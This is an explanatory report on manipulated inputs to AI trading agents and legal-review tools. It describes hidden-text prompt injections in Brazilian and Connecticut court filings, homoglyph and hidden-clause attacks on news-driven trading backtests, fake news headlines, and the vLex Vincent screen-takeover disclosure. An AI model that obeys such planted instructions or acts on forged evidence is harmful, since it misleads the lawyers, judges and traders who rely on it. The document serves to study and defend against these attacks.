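# Security of AI trading and legal-advice tools against manipulated inputs

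## How trading and legal tools take in outside text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read documents for securities traders and lawyers. A trading tool reads news and social-media posts about a company and produces an opinion on its shares or an order to buy or sell them. A legal tool reads contracts, court filings or case law and answers questions from a lawyer or judge. Much of this text is untrusted, meaning that the tool has to read it but its operator doesn't control who wrote it. Someone who wants a particular trade or legal answer can therefore try to get it by publishing a post or filing a document, without breaking into any system.

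### A headline on its way to an order

Trading programs that use news collect text from newswires, press-release services, X, Reddit and investor forums, typically without checking whether it is true. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of trading agents built on language models, assumes an attacker who can only post in a channel of this kind. The attacker knows nothing about the agent's prompt or model, cannot change its code and has no control over Reuters or the Associated Press. Other attacks require more access. Corrupting a curated archive that a model searches, for instance, requires permission to write to the archive, whereas posting to an open news feed requires only an account.

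Next, the program matches the headline to a stock. Simple systems search for the company's name or its ticker, the short symbol under which its shares trade, so whoever writes the headline determines which stock the program picks. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different computer code, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". One in the name or ticker can break the match, so that the program links the headline to the wrong stock or to none.

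Then the model reads. In some systems it only labels the headline as good or bad news, and a separate program combines the label with a numerical price forecast. In others the model makes the whole decision. Wang and Saxena write their agent as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m holds the day's prices, trading volume and technical indicators, and x holds the news, posts and commentary. The agent outputs an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two prices at which to close the position later, one to take a profit and one to limit a loss. The attacker controls only part of x. The agent is 130 lines of Python around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Earlier academic designs made many calls and took minutes over each decision, and Wang and Saxena argue that by then the news no longer gives a trader an advantage. This need for speed also discourages checking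 whether a story is true.

The decision finally goes to a broker as an order. Outsiders add no text at this step, and a fully automatic system places the order without a person reading anything.

### A contract on its way to a lawyer

A supplier sends a draft contract, and the buyer's lawyer uploads it to a review tool. Software extracts the text from the PDF or Word file. The supplier controls everything in that file, including what a person would not notice on the screen. CNJ (2026), a technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice on AI in the courts, lists the places in a court filing where someone could plant an instruction: the body of the petition, an attachment, hidden text, the file's metadata, a comment, or an invisible layer. Someone could use the same places in a contract file. Once both sides have edited the draft, the plain extracted text no longer shows which side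 wrote a given sentence.

If the file is long or there are many files, the tool may split the text into passages and retrieve those most similar to the question. The supplier of the text cannot run this search but can influence which passages it retrieves through the wording of the text.

The question comes from the lawyer or the tool's vendor. A typical one, from *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026), is whether a contract contains a service-level agreement, a promise about how well the service will perform. The supplier has no access to the question, though an experienced one can guess most of what a buyer will ask. The model writes an answer and the lawyer reads it. If the answer cites a clause, the lawyer can look it up, but if the tool misses a clause and the answer is that none exists, the lawyer can find the error only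 by reading the contract.

### Instructions, false facts and disguise

Prompt injection is text placed in a tool's input that is meant to give the model instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the model, and indirect when the instruction is inside a document, page or post that the tool reads for someone else. Nearly all the injections that matter for trading feeds and contracts are indirect.

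Information injection is the placing of a false factual claim, without any instruction, where the tool will treat it as evidence. One example is an invented report of a chief executive's arrest. Wang and Saxena, who use the term for attacks on trading agents, found that such claims changed trades far more often than planted instructions did.

Legal documents may also contain scope claims, which are statements in a contract that assert, without authority, what a review covers or has already settled. A scope claim is worded as a fact, but it is about the review itself, so a model that accepts it may stop checking for problems. Heimann and colleagues treat scope claims as a separate threat from unauthorised instructions because the commercial filters they tested were not built to detect scope claims.

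Disguise is a way of delivering text, whether that text is an instruction or a falsehood. Hidden text is text that a machine extracts from a page or file but a human reader does not see, such as white letters on a white background. Homoglyphs are visible characters that look like ordinary letters. Some official definitions do not separate disguise from instruction. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from a Brazilian judicial body, defines prompt injection as the insertion of *hidden* commands into a text. This definition is too narrow to base defenses on, because an instruction in plain view on page 40 of a contract can also manipulate a model.

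### Why the model does not keep orders apart from evidence

Older software can largely avoid this problem by separating data from commands. A programmer can send a customer's name to a database through a channel reserved for data, and the database will not run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such channel. It receives the operator's standing instructions, the lawyer's question and the supplier's contract as one long sequence of word fragments. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the operator's words more weight. This training usually works, but attackers look for wording that makes it fail.

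LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, an article for lawyers considering AI agents, collects the industry's own admissions about the problem. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list and writes that "it is unclear if there are foolproof methods of prevention". OpenAI calls it "an open challenge for agent security". Current models still refuse many planted instructions, and developers can add controls outside the model.

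Even a perfect separation of instructions from evidence would not stop information injection, though. A false headline looks like evidence, and a model that treats it as evidence is doing what its operator asked.

### Why finance and law are hard cases

A trading agent's job is to react to news, so it cannot treat news as suspect in the way that a restaurant-booking assistant can, with little loss, distrust any instruction it finds on a web page. Wang and Saxena call this the agent's input contract, under which it takes news as evidence and acts on it. An agent that trades on plausible fake news therefore breaks none of its rules. They conclude that no filter that looks only at content can tell an invented report of an executive's arrest from a genuine one of the same form. Telling them apart requires either a provenance check, which verifies where an item came from, or the agent's own market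 data. This conclusion is perhaps a little too strong, since a clumsy forger may get the executive's name wrong and the text alone would then reveal the forgery, but it seems right for careful forgeries.

Contracts are hard to filter for a different reason. They consist largely of orders ("the supplier shall deliver"), so a filter that searches for commands will find them on every page. Heimann and colleagues add that some of these commands may legitimately be addressed to AI reviewers, which are now common. A filter therefore has to distinguish instructions by their purpose, because their presence alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

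Writers also have a motive to manipulate both kinds of tool. A supplier may gain if the buyer's lawyer misses a clause. A forger can sell a stock short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), post false bad news, and buy the shares back after trading agents sell. The supplier runs a greater risk of being identified, because a contract or petition comes from a known party, often with a lawyer's signature, while a post may come from anyone. That may be part of why Heimann and colleagues found few documented cases in contracts, although their own explanation is that automated review is new.

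### Tools that advise and tools that act

Some tools only give advice, and a person decides what to do with it, while others place orders or send emails themselves. The same model can do either, depending on the permissions it is given. Brokers changed these permissions quickly in 2026.

On 27 May Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside services. An agent can trade only in a dedicated account that the customer funds, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* it can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and the customer bears the losses. A later Robinhood product page, *Put institutional power to work*, advertises approval of each trade as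 the default. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026), a commercial review site's test of live accounts, found that this is true of the agents built into Robinhood's own app, but for outside agents the approval setting is off unless the customer turns it on.

Interactive Brokers began more cautiously. When it announced its link to Claude on 1 June, it promised that clients would approve every trade, with the model drafting each instruction and the client submitting it (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On 21 October, the company announced Autonomous Trading, in which the AI submits orders alone. According to the company's page *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the AI trades inside a separate partition that the client funds with cash, without margin, short selling or penny stocks. The client must first have approved at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The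 page still describes the service as "planned" for eligible clients in four of the group's companies. It also warns that clients who link an AI provider, including agents that work through a web browser, give it "full control of your account, without any controls or limits", which seems inconsistent with the partition.

At Public, a smaller American broker, the customer approves a strategy once. In the process described in the guide that Public (2026) published in March, the software prompts the customer for amounts and conditions, then shows the whole workflow for approval. After that, according to Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, the company neither announces trades in advance nor waits for confirmation, and nobody can reverse a completed trade. Public also lets customers use Claude to research securities and place orders from a conversation.

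By early November Inskip counted seven brokers, of the 14 she tests, that ran an MCP server of their own. Her findings on what stands between an agent and the market come down to this:

| Broker | Usual route to an order | Exception or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Client submits each order | Autonomous Trading, for clients who qualify |
| Robinhood | Outside agent trades in its own account | Approval is optional for outside agents |
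| Public (Agentic Brokerage) | Client approves a strategy once | Agent then runs unattended |
| Webull | Client confirms orders sent through the hosted server | Locally run software can trade without confirmation |
| tastytrade | Agent must first make a dry run of the exact order | An unattended agent can pass this check alone |
| Moomoo | Client chooses whether to require approval | Agent trades in the client's main account |
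| TradeStation | Client confirms each order | Broker documents little of its safety design |

How exposed these agents are to false news depends on what their owners ask them to do. A rule to buy when a price falls 3% uses only numbers from an exchange, so it gives an attacker no text to fake. One of Robinhood's sample requests has the agent search news and industry reports for "little-known tickers", where a false story presumably competes with fewer real ones. Another has it weigh social-media sentiment. Public allows trades to depend on news and external websites that it does not verify. In March, its guide listed scanning media and social signals as "coming soon" and gave the example of an agent that adds a stock to a watchlist when it is rumoured to be joining the S&P 500.

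Having a person approve orders helps, but less than it may appear to. When a forged news story misleads the model, the customer sees a proposed order and a news summary that are both based on the forgery, and would have to open the source to find it.

Legal tools mostly give advice. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, who describe how these tools operate, work at Ivo AI, a contract-review company, and give no figures on how many firms use them. LLRX describes agents that vendors now promise law firms for tracking court deadlines on dockets, identifying privileged correspondence, taking on new clients and tidying inboxes. An agent that can read an inbox and send messages could pass a client's confidences to a stranger, a more serious harm than a wrong answer about a clause.

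Courts also use these tools, and Brazil has adopted them more widely than most countries. Por Dentro de Minas, a local news site, reported in 2025 that the National Council of Justice had counted 140 AI initiatives in 62 courts. One tool, Galileu, began at the regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul, and the labour courts' national council later extended it to the whole country, according to a court statement in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Judges and their staff use it to help draft rulings, according to Marques in *Prompt injection*. A second assistant, Chat-JT, checks every interaction for signs of injection and warns the user when the risk is high, according to minutes of the regional labour court TRT-9. The minutes also list tampering with draft rulings as a danger and state that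 the AI should never make the final decision in a case.

### Two measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the tool's output, but studies differ on what counts as a change. Wang and Saxena record the agent's decision without the attack, then run it repeatedly with the attack (ten times in their main tests) and count every run in which the action or the number of shares differs. Suppose the agent would have held a stock, and in ten runs with a false headline it buys seven times, sells once and holds twice. The success rate is 80%, although an attacker who needed a purchase succeeded only 70% of the time. This definition also includes an order for 95 shares where the agent would have bought 100, but excludes runs where only the stop-loss price changes. Models also vary a little from run to run, so interpreting the success rate requires knowing how often the decision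 changes when the added headline is harmless.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. If a filter with a 5% false positive rate checks 1,000 clean contracts and ten that carry an attack, and catches nine of the attacks, it raises 59 alarms, of which 50 are false. A lawyer who gets more than five false alarms for every real one will soon stop reading them.

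The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per piece of text or per contract. Heimann and colleagues split each contract into pieces, 512 tokens (word fragments) long for most filters, and count the contract as flagged if any piece triggers the filter. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean pieces would then flag about a third of clean 40-piece contracts, if its errors were independent. Because a filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, Wang and Saxena want the attack success rate against a defence to be reported at a fixed false positive rate.

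A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who makes many attempts. LLRX gives the example of a defence that stops all but one in 10,000 attempts. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that fails against a model once will probably fail again, and one that works will probably keep working against every firm that uses the same model.

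## Recorded attacks on trading agents, courts and legal software

Most of the cases made public in 2026 came from courts, most of them Brazilian. Litigants or their lawyers hid instructions in filings, and the courts found them. No published account describes a judgment that changed as a result. The only confirmed loss of money was in March 2025, when a thief took 55.5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from the wallet of an AI agent called AIXBT, though not by feeding it false news. Security researchers also demonstrated a flaw in Vincent, a legal research assistant, and the vendor then fixed it.

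### The Parauapebas petition

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, Brazil, decided a farm machinery driver's claim for overtime and other pay (case ATOrd 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130). His lawyers' opening petition contained a sentence, in white text on a white page, instructing artificial intelligence to answer the petition superficially and not to challenge the attached documents.

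The sentence used the verb *contestar*, which in a Brazilian court means to file the defendant's answer. Read literally, it was meant for a tool that the employer's lawyers might use to draft their defence. The two lawyers who signed the petition say the same. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they deny trying to manipulate a judge and say they wanted to protect their client from AI. The judge, Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior, held that they meant to mislead whichever tool read the petition, the employer's or the court's. English-language accounts tend to omit this ambiguity. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026), an article from the American law firm Jones Walker, describes an instruction to the tribunal's AI. The lawyers' account of their target is plausible but a poor defence, because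 sabotaging an opponent's work is also bad faith.

Galileu, the labour courts' drafting assistant, did read the sentence. Accounts differ on who found it. An article from OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, reports that the court found it while analysing the file. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, which quotes the ruling at length, reports that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspect content. *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), from the news agency Folhapress, adds that the court then made the sentence visible by changing the font colour. The regional court told reporters that the judge made his decision after a human check, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. These accounts are compatible, since Galileu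 detected the hidden text and a person then read it and worked out its purpose.

The judge acknowledged that no harm resulted. The employer never filed a defence, so there was no opposing draft to weaken, and the worker won part of his claim by default. The case also does not show whether Galileu would have followed the instruction. If the block worked as the court describes, the model never processed the sentence, and the case tests only the filter in front of it.

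The judge fined the two lawyers jointly 10% of the value of the claim, or R$84,250 (about US$16,000). The maximum was 20%. He did not fine the client, reasoning that only a lawyer drafts a petition. Two days later, the Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution and opened disciplinary proceedings.

One of the two lawyers said that she was a former partner of the other, worked in different areas of law and had no access to the file before the judgment. The bar lifted her suspension at the end of May, after a technical check failed to confirm that she had touched the electronic file, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. The fine remained in dispute, and Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reported in October that the lawyers still hoped for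 a reversal.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would try prompt injection on courts that were adopting AI. He called this a thought exercise and hoped he would be wrong. The first American case, filed by someone who was not a lawyer, came eight months later in Connecticut.

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. A court clerk had denied his motion for default, which asks a court to rule against an opponent who has failed to respond. On 24 July 2026 he filed another such motion, with tiny white text at the top and bottom of the document. According to JetStream, a security company, the text contained instructions for any AI system reading the motion to agree with it and treat the clerk's denial as an error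 to correct in Elliott's favour.

Connecticut's courts do not run AI over filings, so no tool read the text, and a person found it on paper. Lee and Wood write that Judge Walter Spader caught it on a printout, and Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, add that he noticed unusual white space. TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale*, an Italian news report on what seems to be the same case, instead describes a clerk becoming suspicious of the spacing. The order, as Berman (2026) quotes it in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, says "the Court" identified the text, which could mean the judge or the clerk. The first two accounts, both from American law firms, are probably more reliable.

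Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself, but Elliott's next filings contained more hidden messages. On 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically and required him to file on paper, in person, but did not fine him (docket AAN-CV-25-6066141-S). Paper filing counters this method because white text leaves no ink on a printed page, so if the court later scans the page, the scan will contain only what a reader can see.

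Spader found no American precedent and cited the Parauapebas ruling instead, according to a Brazilian regional court's announcement, which Veja reported. He also reasoned that the absence of AI in his own court did not settle the matter, because the instruction "was aimed at whatever tool any reader might use", and its readers included the defendant's lawyers.

### More filings in Brazil

A technical note on the website of TRT-7, another Brazilian labour court, describes prompt injection as no longer hypothetical. The press reported two more cases in June 2026. A judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined one lawyer a total of R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). In Rondônia, the bar suspended a lawyer while it investigated him, before it had formally received the judge's report (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026).

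In September the practice appeared in the country's two highest courts, the Supreme Federal Court (STF) and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which hears appeals on federal law. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) gives the fullest list of cases. The article also promotes a company's detection product, so its less well-documented cases deserve some caution, but other outlets confirm both STF cases.

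| Court | What the hidden text sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| STJ, Sixth Panel (September) | A reading of a criminal appeal in the defence's favour | Referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| STJ, Second Panel (same day) | Not reported | Fine of 10% of the claim, paid by a municipality |
| STF, Justice Zanin (September) | Success for the appeal | Fine of two minimum wages, and referrals |
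| STF, Justice Moraes (30 September) | Refusal by a chatbot of every command | Fine of R$5,000, and referrals |
| São Paulo, 9th Labour Court (by October) | A draft judgment dismissing a worker's claim | Fine of ten minimum wages on two lawyers |
| STJ (reported 20 October) | A more favourable view of an appeal | Fine of R$20,000 |

Macia (2026) reported in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer in Zanin's case admitted what he had done and spoke of "anguish". Zanin denied using AI for his votes. If that is true, the text could at most have affected an earlier step, such as a summary or the sorting of appeals.

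In the Moraes case, the hidden line was an instruction for a chatbot to refuse all commands. It was in the header of a petition for a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's seat of government. Had it worked, a tool would presumably have stopped producing anything useful about the petition. That is closer to disabling the tool than to influencing its output, and it is hard to see how it would have helped the defendant. According to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026), the lawyer denied inserting the line and said he had received the finished document from a colleague and only filed it.

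The accounts again differ on who caught the line. Agência Brasil credits the court's technical staff, while Estado de Minas credits Maria Shield, a security module of the court's AI platform. As in Parauapebas, software probably flagged the line and people then assessed it. The staff classified the line as a possible jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules) or an attempt to override the system's instructions.

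The STJ's presidency also ordered that such attempts be certified in the case records. Bonin (2026) reported on 11 November, in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings.

### Why courts punish an attempt that failed

These judges all relied on existing law. According to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the Parauapebas court applied two articles of the Civil Procedure Code. Article 5 requires everyone in a lawsuit to act in good faith. Article 77 forbids obstructing the court and making "illegal innovations" in the factual or legal state of the matter in dispute, and a serious breach counts as an act against the dignity of justice. Moraes cited the same duties and the duty to state facts truthfully.

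The "illegal innovation" rule seems an awkward fit because it better suits a party who alters the disputed property during the case than one who writes in white text. A bigger difficulty is the sixth paragraph of article 77, which exempts lawyers from the fine for acts against the dignity of justice and leaves their discipline to the bar. That looks like a serious argument for the two lawyers in Pará, unless the fine can stand on the separate ground of bad-faith litigation, which the press reports also mention. The exemption might also explain why the STJ's Second Panel fined the municipality rather than its attorney, who had signed the appeal. Moraes nevertheless fined the lawyer directly.

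In Connecticut, Spader reached a similar result by relying on the filer's signature. Anyone who signs a filing there certifies good faith under sections 4-2(b) and 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, and Spader found hidden instructions incompatible with that certification. He also compared them to an *ex parte* communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. Existing AI rules helped him less. The one Connecticut had adopted in June 2026 requires filers to verify what a tool produces, but Elliott had tampered with what a tool might read.

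Both countries punish the attempt even when it fails. "The wrong lies in the attempt," Spader wrote. The judge in Parauapebas conceded that the case had suffered no harm but said the fine should teach a lesson. The STJ said in October that failure does not automatically make an attempt less serious. This approach is sensible because success depends mostly on the reader's software, which the person who planted the text usually knows little about.

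This reasoning relies heavily on concealment. Spader wrote that the integrity of a filing depends on the reader seeing what the filer wrote. Hidden text fails that test, but an instruction to AI reviewers in ordinary black type would pass it, as would a visible claim about what a review has already settled. A court could still find bad faith in either, but the comparison with a secret approach to the judge would no longer support that finding. None of the recorded rulings deals with visible text.

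Courts have been less careful about who wrote the hidden prompts. CIJMG treats such prompts as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud, unlike the careless errors of lawyers who fail to check a chatbot's work. Whoever typed the text surely acted deliberately, but others whose names are on the document may not have, as the lifted suspension in Pará suggests. Lawyers reuse templates and share drafts, and Estado de Minas warns that a borrowed draft can carry a hidden command into an honest filing. Moraes rejected ignorance as an excuse, which gives lawyers a reason to inspect what they sign, but failing to inspect a document is a breach of the duty of care, which is a lesser fault than fraud.

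Whether fines of this size deter anyone depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that undetected hidden text raises the expected award by 2% of the claim, and that a court that detects it imposes a fine of 10% of the claim. The attempt is then profitable on average if the chance of detection is below about one in six. The risk of losing their licence probably deters lawyers more than the fine does, but litigants without a licence, like Elliott, don't face that risk.

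### The flaw in Vincent

Vincent is the AI assistant of vLex, a legal research company. Clio, which makes software for law firms, bought vLex for $1 billion in late 2025. In December of that year, the security firm PromptArmor published *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, which describes how an attack through a single uploaded document could affect a user of Vincent.

The document contained a fake witness quotation in white text on a white background. When a user asked Vincent to list the document's quotations, it included this one. The quotation contained web-page code, which the user's browser ran as if it belonged to vLex's own site. In the demonstration, the code covered the conversation with a copy of the vLex login page and sent anything typed there to the attacker. Because Vincent stores conversations, the code could run again each time the user reopened the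 conversation. PromptArmor judged that an attacker could also have stolen the tokens that keep a user logged in and used them to reach client files.

PromptArmor also said that it could not run code on vLex's servers and found no way to take other customers' data. It reported the flaw privately, and vLex made changes in line with its recommendations before publication. The account describes a test and mentions no victims. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it benefits from alarming disclosures, but vLex's decision to change the product suggests the flaw was real.

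Lee and Wood compare this case with the two from the spring and summer and argue that the attack was the same each time. They say the cases differed in whether anything screened the document before the model read it and in what the tool could do with its output. The Connecticut case involved no model, the Parauapebas case had a filter, and Vincent had a model without a filter, whose answers could act on the user's screen. They conclude that only the courtroom attempts were harmless.

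Their point about output is right and useful to anyone buying such a tool, but the attacks differed somewhat. Elliott's text told a model what to conclude. The passage in Vincent didn't need to change the model's judgement, because the user had asked for quotations and the tool supplied what looked like one. The failure came afterwards, when the software around the model treated quoted text as live code. A model that resisted every planted instruction might still have repeated the passage. PromptArmor nevertheless calls this a prompt injection, as do Lee and Wood, which tends to make it harder to see that vLex could prevent the harm by changing how the product displays text.

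### Thefts from agents that hold money

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrencies on X and had its own wallet. In March 2025 an intruder got into its operators' control dashboard and had the agent send away 55.5 ether, then worth a little over $100,000 (AI Incident Database, incident 1003). The instruction came through a channel that the agent was supposed to obey, which distinguishes the theft from the attacks on trading agents it is sometimes grouped with. The attacker in Wang and Saxena's study, for example, can only post to a news feed. Making the agent better at judging news would not address the AIXBT problem, which calls for better passwords and tighter permissions.

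In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two web campaigns directed at AI agents that can make payments. These campaigns are closer to the problem of untrusted text, because an attacker needs no access to an agent to publish a web page that it will read. They count as attempts, since they are evidence that somebody thought payment agents were worth attacking but do not confirm any loss.

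Neither case involves a trading agent that bought or sold on a false story. The best-known false report to move a market, the 2013 hoax on the Associated Press's Twitter account, came long before agents built on language models. This record does not show that such agents are safe from false news. Manipulation is easier to discover in a court filing, which is permanent, carries a name and goes to an opponent with every reason to study it. A false post can disappear within the hour, and losing trades are common, so the owner of an agent that traded on the post may never connect it with the loss. A professional firm that did make the connection would have little wish to publicize it.

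### The attacks that nobody found

The STJ's forty filings are the largest number in the public record, but calculating a rate of attempts would require knowing how many filings the court checked and what share of hidden commands its checks catch. Forty detections imply about 44 filings with hidden commands if the checks catch nine in ten, and 400 if they catch one in ten. Some of the forty may also have been unintentional, if a template carried an old command into the filing of a lawyer who didn't know about it.

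The growth in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret. Brazil went from one publicised case in May to at least forty filings in a single court by November. Imitation may explain part of the increase, since the Parauapebas ruling was national news and the reports quoted the hidden sentence in full. But the STJ had also begun to record attempts formally in September, which would raise the count even if attempts had not become more common.

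The known cases are similar, probably because of how courts look for them. When reports describe how the text was hidden, it was usually white or very small, and software can find white text by comparing its colour with that of the page. Elliott's text left a gap that a judge could see on paper. Neither check would have caught a false statement in ordinary type, and a court that did notice one would probably have treated it as a bad argument or a lie, without considering AI.

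Successful attacks are the hardest to detect. In the court cases with a known discovery, someone found the text before it could do damage, or there was no tool for it to affect. These cases are therefore weak evidence that attempts are generally harmless, because a successful one would have produced a summary with an omission or a slightly biased draft, and the judge would have signed it without suspecting anything. Attacks on contracts are even harder to detect than attacks on filings, because contracts are private and a buyer who discovers a bad clause two years later will probably blame the lawyer.

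Courts keep their filings, so they could learn more about hidden text than they have so far. A court could scan several years of old filings and publish how many it had checked and how many contained hidden text, which would give a rate rather than just a count of detections. It could then run its drafting tool on each affected filing with and without the hidden text and compare the drafts. This would give the first evidence from real filings of how often such text works. This approach would still miss visible manipulation, and a tool updated since the filing might behave differently from the version the court used at the time.

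## Backtests of trading models fed altered or false news

No trading agent is publicly confirmed to have lost money on a false story, so the evidence on that risk comes from simulations, mostly in two studies. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered genuine headlines in ways a person would not notice and ran a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on historical prices. Wang and Saxena added false headlines in plain English to unaltered genuine ones.

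### Disguised headlines over 14 months

Rizvani and colleagues built a trading program from two models. A neural network trained on prices from 2013 to 2023 takes the last 50 days of a stock's prices and volumes and forecasts the next day's price. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, matches each headline to one of ten large American companies and scores it from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news). The program averages each stock's scores for the day, averages those daily figures over seven days, and combines the result with the price forecast:

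S = w₁Δ + w₂s

Here Δ is the forecast change in price, s is the seven-day average of the news scores, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The program buys when S is above a threshold, sells short when S is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. Orders go through at the next morning's opening price, so the program never uses information from the future.

With $1 million of simulated money, the program returned 19.22% between February 2024 and April 2025. A version without the news returned 7.9%, so reading headlines added about 11 percentage points.

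The simulated attacker knows one of the ten stocks and can alter that company's headlines on a single day. One version of the attack replaces letters in the company's name with lookalike characters (homoglyphs). The other adds a short hidden clause about bad news at the company. The researchers repeated the simulation for each stock on each day, about 8,000 attacks in all.

FinBERT failed to match 99.1% of headlines disguised with homoglyphs (5,957 of 6,012) to the right company, so the program lost that news. Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines according to the paper's results, or 67% according to its introduction. On 1 August 2024, for example, the hidden clause moved the average score of nine Nvidia headlines from about +0.50 to −0.89. Because the news signal is averaged over seven days, this lowered it by about 0.2 for a week.

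The homoglyph attack reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and the hidden-text attack by 3.18, or between $30,000 and $40,000 on the original $1 million. In the worst case, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points and removed nearly all the profit. The simulation measured this loss over 14 months, so it is roughly 15 points a year, although the paper's abstract calls the full 17.7 points an annual loss. An attacker could not have known in advance to choose that day. Disguising Nvidia's name one day later would have raised the return by 4.58 points.

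These averages are surprisingly large. All the news over 14 months added about 11 points, yet disguising one company's headlines on one day removed a third of that on average. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to a cascade, in which one changed trade alters the cash available for later ones. But a cascade could raise returns as well as lower them, and the reported averages imply that losses outweighed gains by about ten to one. Perhaps the original run was lucky, so almost any disturbance would have made it worse. To find out how much of the loss came from the attack itself, researchers could delete a trivial headline, or delay one order by a day, and measure the change in return.

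### Other models and the same disguises

The researchers then replaced FinBERT with nine other models, which they tested in July and August 2025. The last column below gives the average size of the change in return from disguised names, regardless of whether it was a gain or a loss.

| Model | Right company, clean headline | Right company, disguised name | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Change in return (points) |
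|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 88% | 40% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50% | 43% | 2.0 |
| o3 Pro | 95% | 46% | 86% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 36% | 45% | 2.6 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94% | 36% | 81% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 14% | 46% | 3.5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91% | 12% | 86% | 3.8 |
| FinLLaMA | 91% | 11% | 85% | 3.9 |
| FinGPT | 93% | 13% | 84% | 4.0 |
| FinBERT | 90% | 1% | 66% | 4.5 |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, recognised most of the Cyrillic letters. It resisted hidden text less well, and it became more confident when hidden text reversed its reading. An operator who watched only for low confidence could therefore miss the attack.

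The money figures for these nine models deserve some caution. For each model, the reported share of days on which disguised names affected trading is within a tenth of a percentage point of the drop in matching accuracy. Separate simulations would be unlikely to produce such a close match for all nine, so the researchers may have derived one figure from the other.

The most resistant model, o3, was not the most profitable. Without an attack, the program earned 16.8% with o3 and 19.5% with FinLLaMA. If every change in return were a loss, FinLLaMA would still be the better choice unless the chance of one such attack in 14 months was above about 80%. A firm can avoid this trade-off for homoglyphs because a simple program can convert known look-alike letters back before the model reads them.

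### How realistic the disguises are

Changing an existing headline takes more access than posting a new one. Rizvani and colleagues suggest that a dishonest writer could change it at the source, or that someone could intercept the feed on its way to the trader. They consider tampering inside a large news vendor unlikely, although their own headlines came from one, Refinitiv. Firms that collect web pages themselves are more exposed. Of the four popular programs the researchers checked for extracting text from web pages, only newspaper3k removed some hidden text, and none converted homoglyphs.

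The researchers also surveyed people in the industry in September 2025. Of the 83 invited, 27 replied, including 12 from asset managers and eight from hedge funds. Nineteen said it was at least somewhat common in their industry to use AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading, while four called it rare and two said nobody did it. Nine used or planned to use AI to score the sentiment of news. Sixteen said data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepared the news they used, and the researchers thought this route was the hardest to attack.

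Fifteen respondents thought it "somewhat realistic" that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine thought it "very realistic". The question covered any manipulated or malicious news, so the answers support concern about plain false reports at least as much as about homoglyphs. People who already worry about the problem may have been more willing to reply.

### False claims against planted instructions

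Wang and Saxena tested plain false reports on 15 American stocks, from Apple and Exxon Mobil to smaller companies such as Lumentum, and ran their main test on one trading day. In symbols, their attack success rate is:

ASR(A, t, μ) = (1/R) × Σ 1[πᵣ(m, x + A) ≠ π₀(m, x)]

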